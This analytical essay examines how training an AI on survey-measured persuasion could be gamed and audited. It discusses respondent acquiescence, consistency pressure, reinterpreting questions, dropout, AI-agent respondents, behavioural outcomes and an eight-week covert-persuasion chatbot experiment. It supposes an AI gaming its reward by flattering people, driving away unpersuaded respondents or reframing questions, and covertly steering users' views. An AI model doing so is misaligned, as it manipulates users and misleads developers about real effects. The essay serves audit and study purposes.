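Respondents in those experiments rated whether they had enjoyed the conversation, felt understood and learned a lot. If a newly trained version of the AI raises attitude scores and enjoyment but people report learning no more than before, the attitude gain is suspect. The ratings aren't conclusive, because a polite person may also overstate how much she learned. Asking the attitude questions again some days later, in a survey that never mentions the AI, is a more convincing check.

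The reward model learned partly from signs of approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it to predict the persuasive outcome, but also the person's next reply, her ratings of the conversation, and whether she gave a message a thumbs up. They added these extra tasks to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the attitude data, and judged it only on how well it predicted persuasion. The extra tasks might still have made it slightly favour likeable replies.

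### Agreeing with whatever the question says

Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. In *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), a review of survey methods, Krosnick and Presser report that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. If everyone answered by content alone, the two figures would match.

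People's existing habits in answering surveys cancel out when randomly assigned groups are compared. Such a habit affects the reward only if the conversation strengthens it, for example by tiring people out or getting them used to saying yes.

The reversed item in the British experiments offers some protection against a general tendency to agree. Suppose a conversation makes someone 6 points more inclined to agree with anything. Her agreement that the policy "would have good consequences" rises by 6, but so does her agreement that it "would be a bad idea", and the two changes cancel once the second item is reversed. The remaining item asks whether she opposes or supports the policy. Even if she treats "support" as a kind of agreement, her average across the three items rises by only 2 points, compared with 6 if all three had favoured the policy (own arithmetic).

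Acquiescence also shows up in the separate answers to the opposed statements. A person whose view has changed should agree more with one statement and less with the other. If agreement with both rises after training, some of the reward comes from acquiescence. An auditor can check this at no extra cost if the developer kept the individual answers and not only the average.

When a survey uses a single agree–disagree question, as in the American experiments by Chen and colleagues, arguing both sides is needed to protect against extra agreement. Extra agreement inflates the measured effect of arguing for the policy and reduces the measured effect of arguing against it, so it roughly cancels when the two are averaged. It does not cancel if a system is trained to argue for only one side on a single question.

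### Sticking to the first answer

Respondents' wish to look consistent normally makes the measured effect smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues may have strengthened this wish by showing respondents their initial scores before the conversation and asking them to explain those scores in detail. Someone who has written a paragraph defending a score of 40 may be reluctant to choose 60 a quarter of an hour later.

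The best estimate comes from Jordan and colleagues, who found effects about 20% smaller when people answered the same question before and after. If that applied here, a measured effect of 10 points would have been 12.5 without the first question. An AI that removed all pressure to answer consistently, perhaps by praising people for being open to new ideas, would gain 2.5 points without a better argument (own arithmetic).

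Respondents may also adjust their survey answers to be consistent with what they said in the conversation. If the AI gets a respondent to type that an argument is fair, she may move the slider to match.

Leaving out the pre-measure for a random share of respondents tests for this artifact. If the trained version argues better than the old one, its advantage should be at least as large among people who had no first answer to defend. If the advantage shrinks or disappears, the AI was mainly making people less attached to their earlier score. Without the pre-measure to reduce noise, detecting a 3-point advantage takes about 2,740 respondents and £9,000, instead of 780 respondents and £2,600 (own arithmetic).

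### Changing what the question means

The net zero statement in the British experiments includes the condition that food, fuel and housing would become more expensive. Suppose a respondent opposes the policy because of those costs. The AI tells her that renewable energy will lower bills, and her answer moves from 30 to 60. Her belief about energy prices has changed, which may be a real and important change. But she might still answer 30 if she pictured the higher bills described in the statement.

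If the AI persuades one respondent in ten to read the question this way, the average rises by 3 points (calculated here from invented answers). No figure in the persuasion experiments separates this effect from a change of view. This artifact is also the hardest of these to define, because correcting someone's mistaken idea of what a policy involves is a legitimate way to persuade them.

A differently worded question can show whether respondents changed their view of the policy or only read the original question differently. After the usual items, a developer could ask whether respondents would support net zero if their own bills rose by £300 a year. A change of view should carry over to this question at least partly, whereas a new reading of the old question should not. The extra items must stay out of the reward, because otherwise training can also affect how people read them.

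Another check could use explanations like those Hackenburg and colleagues collected at the end of each session. If people who talked to the trained AI are more likely to say they had misunderstood the policy, and less likely to mention its merits, than people who talked to the untrained version, the AI may have learned to reinterpret the statement. Someone would have to read and sort a sample of the explanations without knowing which version of the AI each person had talked to.

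### People who leave

A conversation can raise the average by driving away the people it fails to persuade. In the earlier example from Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, dropout was 4.1% with the reward model and 2.8% without it. If the additional 1.3% of participants who dropped out would have ended 20 points below everyone else, their absence raises the average by about 0.26 points (0.013 × 20).

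Under the same assumption, dropout would distort the result more for the weakest model in the first experiment. That model's dropout rate was 10.6%, compared with 3.1% in the control group. The extra 7.5 percentage points of dropout would add 1.5 points to its measured effect, which was only 1.24 points (own arithmetic with an invented gap).

When the researchers replaced each missing answer with that person's first answer, the effects shrank only slightly. GPT-4.5's effect in the third experiment fell from 10.50 to 10.08, and the weakest model's effect in the first experiment fell from 1.24 to 1.13.

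The method almost guarantees falls of that size. If 3.8% of people are missing and the researchers assume that none of them moved, an effect of 10.50 shrinks by about 3.8%, to 10.10. The check therefore shows that the results hold if the missing people would not have changed their attitudes. It doesn't cover the possibility that they left because the AI had annoyed them and would have moved away from its position. This hardly matters for an effect of 10 points, but it could matter for a small difference between versions. In the third experiment, 3.6% of people in personalized conversations gave no final answer, compared with 3.0% in the others. If the people who left would have moved 20 points less toward the AI's position than those who stayed, the difference in dropout would add 0.12 points to personalization's measured benefit, more than a quarter of its 0.43 average (own arithmetic).

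There is some evidence that optimization increased dropout. In the second and third experiments, dropout was higher with the reward model in all six comparisons of similar groups with and without it. Overall, it rose from about 2.8% to 3.3%, a difference of nearly three standard errors (own calculation from the published rates). With a 20-point gap, the extra half a percentage point of dropout would add only 0.1 points.

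The cause may be the delay before each reply rather than what the AI wrote. The system had to write and score at least 12 candidate replies before it could send one, so people may have got tired of waiting.

How the developer treats unfinished conversations matters more in a training run than in an experiment. Suppose the average change is 10 points and an irritated respondent would have moved down by 10. If she finishes the survey, her reward is 20 points below average, and the update makes the AI's responses in that conversation less likely. If she leaves and the developer discards the conversation, the update ignores it, which has the same effect as giving it an average score. The AI therefore does 20 points better by driving her away. Counting unfinished conversations as no change reduces this advantage to 10 points and also penalizes the AI for losing a persuadable person (own arithmetic).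 An auditor should ask for the dropout rate at each stage of training and the rule the developer used to score people who left.

### Answers that come from an AI

Some respondents may be AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves, and others may be people who copy answers from a chatbot. Suppose 5% of respondents are agents, and their answers move 40 points whenever the AI uses a phrase that they treat as a cue to agree. Even if no person changes her mind, the phrase adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 points to the average (own arithmetic), which is more than most real improvements would add.

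Without optimization, the same agents could just as easily make persuasion look weaker. If they ignored the argument, a 10-point effect would shrink to 9.5. Training pushes the error upward, because it favours whatever phrases the agents respond to.

#### How common it is

Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an agent that passed nearly all the standard checks for inattentive respondents. This showed that agents could take surveys undetected, but it did not show that many do. Van der Stigchel and colleagues published a critical reply, and Westwood and Frederick (2026) responded with evidence that, in their view, contamination is already substantial. Rothschild and colleagues (2026) then questioned that evidence.

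The most direct measurement so far supports the sceptics, at least for Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT every week. It found that ChatGPT helped with a study while the person was taking it in 1.0% of 712,930 submissions, and it detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

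Earlier published estimates of AI use ranged from 0% to 35%, partly because they counted different things. Among the 408 people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. Asking people whether they have ever used AI will therefore give a much higher figure than counting affected answers. People are also more likely to use AI to summarize a scientific text than to move a slider. Autonomous agents are a separate problem, and they made up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms in a 2026 comparison by Gordon and colleagues.

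Researchers also disagree about how much a given amount of contamination changes results. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10% of answers reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI help on 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. The answers in that 4.4% would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points to add that much (own arithmetic), so the 40 points assumed above are not excessive.

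If 1% of responses came from agents or were copied from AI, and those responses moved 40 points in the intended direction, they would add 0.4 points to the average change. The true figure could be higher, because most of the 408 people also used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe, and because AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, such as one with a 15-minute conversation. It could also be lower, because 40% of the affected submissions contained only a single exchange with ChatGPT, and someone who uses it only to write an explanation of her views does not affect the attitude score.

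#### How to find it

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used a language model to judge whether each person could write a coherent answer, and a trick question to test whether they had read the instructions. These checks would not have stopped a modern AI agent. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), agents built on three small open models passed the attention checks on both pages of a test survey in every run.

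The 1% figure is a weak guide to the future because such agents cost so little. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three ran on a single computer and cost nothing beyond electricity, while the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. A £2.25 session pays about $3 at the exchange rate used earlier, so each of these agents could make a profit, although a long conversation would raise the cost of the paid ones.

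No single check caught all nine agents. An automated bot test caught two agents in every run, a record of pasted text caught two others, and a hidden instruction on the page caught the remaining five. A survey with all three checks would have caught every run (own reading of the published failure rates). However, the researchers had not adapted the agents to avoid the checks, and real people sometimes paste text too.

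Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. This helps persuasion studies because each respondent writes several messages. A developer should keep those messages for later checks.

The rewards may also reveal the agents. If people's attitudes change by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 and a bell-curve distribution, about 2% of people should move by more than 40 points. An extra 5% of respondents moving that far would roughly triple the number of very large changes (own arithmetic). If a version's advantage disappears when an analyst excludes a small group with very large changes, the developer should read what that group wrote.

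Removing a few workers could also help a lot, since 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data. Rejecting individual answers is unlikely to deter these workers, because researchers approved 99.6% of affected submissions for payment. Tracking workers across many studies would probably work better. This matters especially in a long training run, where a frequent participant could supply dozens of rewards.

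### Which artifacts have appeared under optimization

Only the increase in dropout was observed in an experiment that optimized persuasion on real people, and waiting times may explain that increase. The optimization was fairly light, since the reward model only chose between replies.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. This suggests that training on human reactions can make a model flatter people, though the reward measured approval rather than attitudes.

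The closest case with simulated listeners is the model that Liu and colleagues trained with double weight on the belief questions. It continued to get favourable answers from the listeners but won fewer acceptances. This resembles a respondent whose survey answers improve while her view stays the same, although language models gave all the answers here.

Researchers have measured demand effects, acquiescence, consistency pressure and AI-written answers in ordinary surveys, so the data could contain these artifacts. It is a prediction that training would enlarge them. It is also a prediction that an AI would learn to redefine the question, and there isn't a good estimate of that effect even from ordinary surveys.

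The prediction is more plausible for large artifacts than for small ones. Because of respondent noise, a habit that adds 0.1 points by making people polite is as hard to learn as one that adds 0.1 points by informing them. A short run of a few thousand conversations could pick up only habits that add about a point or more. A request for a favour, or a phrase that many AI respondents react to, might add that much. Learning smaller artifacts would take a long run or a reward model trained on far more conversations.

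## Whether survey gains carry over to behaviour and everyday use

Respondents are less likely to sign a petition in their own name or give away money they could keep just to be polite than they are to move a slider, which has no consequences for them. If conversations that earned a higher survey reward also produced more signatures and donations, a developer could worry less about survey artifacts.

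### Petitions, donations and clicks

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults from Prolific. Each participant rated a real petition and the organisation behind it, then talked with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The causes included nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Anyone who wanted to sign went to a separate website and entered a name and email address, and the researchers counted a signature only if the person finished every step. About a fifth of the participants, the control group, talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

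| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from a bonus of 50p to £4 | +8p | Not measured |
| Clicked up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

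The clicking result loses statistical significance without the petition on child poverty, but the effects on signing are large and hold up in several checks. The accompanying changes in attitude were fairly small. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 (own arithmetic).

### Why attitudes ranked the strategies badly

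A developer who trains on attitudes needs the versions that change attitudes most to also be the ones that get people to act. A positive average effect on both outcomes is not enough. These experiments found no sign of such a link. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

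With so few conditions, neither correlation is precise. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79 (own arithmetic), so a moderate relationship is still possible. Giving people facts and evidence about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes but the smallest on signing, at 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model choose among all the techniques had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. A developer who chose the strategy with the largest effect on attitudes would therefore have had an effect on signing 7.5 points below the best available.

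Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the ceiling of the attitude scale could explain this difference and concluded that it could not. Recruiting opponents to strengthen the attitude signal would therefore select the people whose behaviour changes least. A system trained on signatures might instead learn to mobilize supporters without convincing anyone.

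Behaviour can also change while beliefs hardly do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budgets. The AI's advice, usually to cut back, changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation stayed largely the same, so a reward based on that understanding would have shown almost no change.

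### A donation from a £1 bonus

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the amount donated as its main outcome. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they had to type their arguments.

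| Group | People | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI was about 3.2 times as effective as the canvassers (nearly three times in an earlier version of the paper). The ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people. The direct difference of 14.7p is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. If that difference is right and the canvassers' true effect lies within its interval, the AI was between 2.3 and 11 times as effective (own arithmetic).

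The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve rather than argue about the issue in general, because earlier research had found this approach effective at producing action. The result therefore doesn't show that a system trained to change attitudes would raise as much money.

The effect also faded. When the researchers offered people a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Attitude changes in the other experiments lasted slightly better. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3).

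### Why behaviour suits audits better than updates

These outcomes are harder to fake than a slider answer, but it can be done. A participant may give away part of a bonus to please the researchers, especially if she received the money minutes earlier. An AI agent that fills in surveys could sign a petition with an invented name, and the researchers did not keep the names and addresses people entered.

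Noise is the bigger problem for training. Signing a petition is a yes/no outcome, with a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points. The most useful pre-measure would be the same outcome recorded before the conversation, but a person can't sign the same petition twice. Earlier support for the cause also helps predict who will sign, but less accurately.

In the second petition experiment, the best and worst strategies for changing attitudes differed by 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes about 110 people per group if first and final answers correlate at 0.79, as they did in the British policy experiments. The best and worst strategies for getting people to sign differed by 7.5 percentage points, which takes about 700 people per group to detect (own arithmetic).

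Donations are also noisy, as the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 43p. Detecting a 3p difference between two versions would therefore take about 3,200 people per group, compared with 390 per group for a difference of 3 scale points (own calculations).

Changes in rare actions are even harder to detect. Suppose a better version makes an action 10% more common. If half of people already take the action, the share rises from 50% to 55%, and detecting the change takes about 1,560 people per group. If only 2% do, the share rises to 2.2%, and detecting the change takes about 80,600 people per group (own arithmetic). Most political actions that matter, such as volunteering or giving to a campaign, are probably closer to 2%.

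David Rand, a senior author of the candidate experiments, reported that about one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed their voting intention, but he cautioned that intentions are not votes (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). Voting is common, but no developer could use individual votes as a reward because ballots are secret.

An occasional behavioural test is affordable. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in petition signing between an early and a late version of a model would cost about £28,800 at £3.30 per person (own arithmetic). Repeating that comparison at each of 500 updates would cost over £14 million, but an auditor needs only one or two such tests to find out whether behaviour also changed when measured attitudes rose.

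### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Kalla tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

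Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the covert effect would be less than 1 point, by my calculation.

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. If answers eight weeks apart also correlate at 0.7, the 95% interval for the covert effect is about −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations (own arithmetic, ignoring dropout). Groups of that size are too small to reliably distinguish such a small effect from zero. But even the top of the interval is little more than a quarter of the open conversation's effect, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

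The next table shows how many people it would take to detect each effect against a control group with 80% power (own arithmetic).

| Correlation between first and final answers | Covert effect (0.034): people per group | Open conversation (0.36): people per group |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-measure | 13,600 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 10,200 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 | 62 |
| 0.79 | 5,100 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 23 |

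The correlation of 0.79 comes from answers given in a single session. Over eight weeks, people follow the news and change their minds for other reasons, so 0.7 or less is a safer assumption. A pre-measure would then reduce the required sample by about half at most.

Those samples are only large enough to test whether covert persuasion works at all. Detecting that one version is a third more persuasive than another would take nine times as many people, or about 62,000 per group at a correlation of 0.7.

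Training on this outcome looks close to hopeless. In survey conversations, the average effect was about 10 points, with a true spread of 2 points between conversations. If the spread shrinks in proportion to the effect, it falls to about 0.17 points in the covert setting. Matching the information in one noise-free reward would then take about 7,800 real ones, compared with 57 in a survey (own arithmetic, using a residual standard deviation of 15). Each reward would also cover eight weeks of chats about recipes, emails and other topics, without showing which message mattered.

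A company with millions of users could find enough people but could not shorten the eight weeks. Ten updates, each based on the results of the one before, would take a year and a half. A developer who wanted a covertly persuasive system would therefore probably train it on open conversations in surveys and hope that the skill carried over.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Kalla concludes that survey gains probably do not carry over to everyday use, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli agrees that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the world, and finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that turning this ability into real influence may be hard.

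Getting people to talk at all is a large obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes an American political firm that sent over 3 million text messages and got just over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about 1.2 per 100 messages. If each message went to a different person and each conversation moved someone by 10 points, the average effect across everyone texted would be about 0.12 points (own arithmetic). Detecting an effect that small would take about 260,000 people per group, even with a pre-measure.

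Election results are much weaker evidence. In the November 2026 American midterms, advertisers spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, mostly for Republicans, and the Democrats won easily. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* also reports that covert foreign accounts struggled to reach real voters, though some operations may still be undiscovered. There was no randomized control group, so nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads. An effect of 1 percentage point could easily go unnoticed in a national result and still decide a close race. Ads and fake accounts are also quite different from a chatbot that someone uses every day.

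The evidence can also be read the opposite way, because researchers have tried very few covert designs. Kalla's experiment tested one policy, with a chatbot that addressed it only when the topic came up. Other designs have given different results. In a study described in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side. The writers' own views moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias did not prevent this. But the researchers had asked them to write about the issue, which guaranteed exposure to the AI's position. In everyday use, people would be exposed to it only if the topic came up.

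Secrecy itself is unlikely to have weakened the covert chatbot, because neither of two experiments on disclosure suggests that hiding a chatbot's purpose makes its arguments less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they first read a card disclosing the chatbot's purpose and exact instructions. The estimated reduction was at least 2 points on each of 60 British policy issues, but the method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. That estimate has a margin of about 4 points either way, so disclosure could have modestly reduced persuasion there too.

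Low exposure is a more likely cause. If the policy came up for only one person in ten, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 among those who heard the argument, almost the same as in the open conversation. If it came up for half of the people, the effect among those who heard it would be only about 0.07, and the covert arguments must have been weak (own arithmetic). The first case is more worrying because a company could raise exposure by having its chatbot mention the policy more often.

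An analyst could use the chat logs to distinguish these cases. The topic also comes up with the unmodified chatbot, so the analyst could compare only the people in each group who raised it. Canvassing experiments allow the same kind of comparison when canvassers visit the control group with an unrelated message. The method works as long as the analyst goes by the first time the topic arose, before the covert chatbot could influence what people discussed. If one person in ten raised it, detecting an effect of 0.34 among them would take about 1,360 people per group without a pre-measure, instead of 13,600 (own arithmetic).
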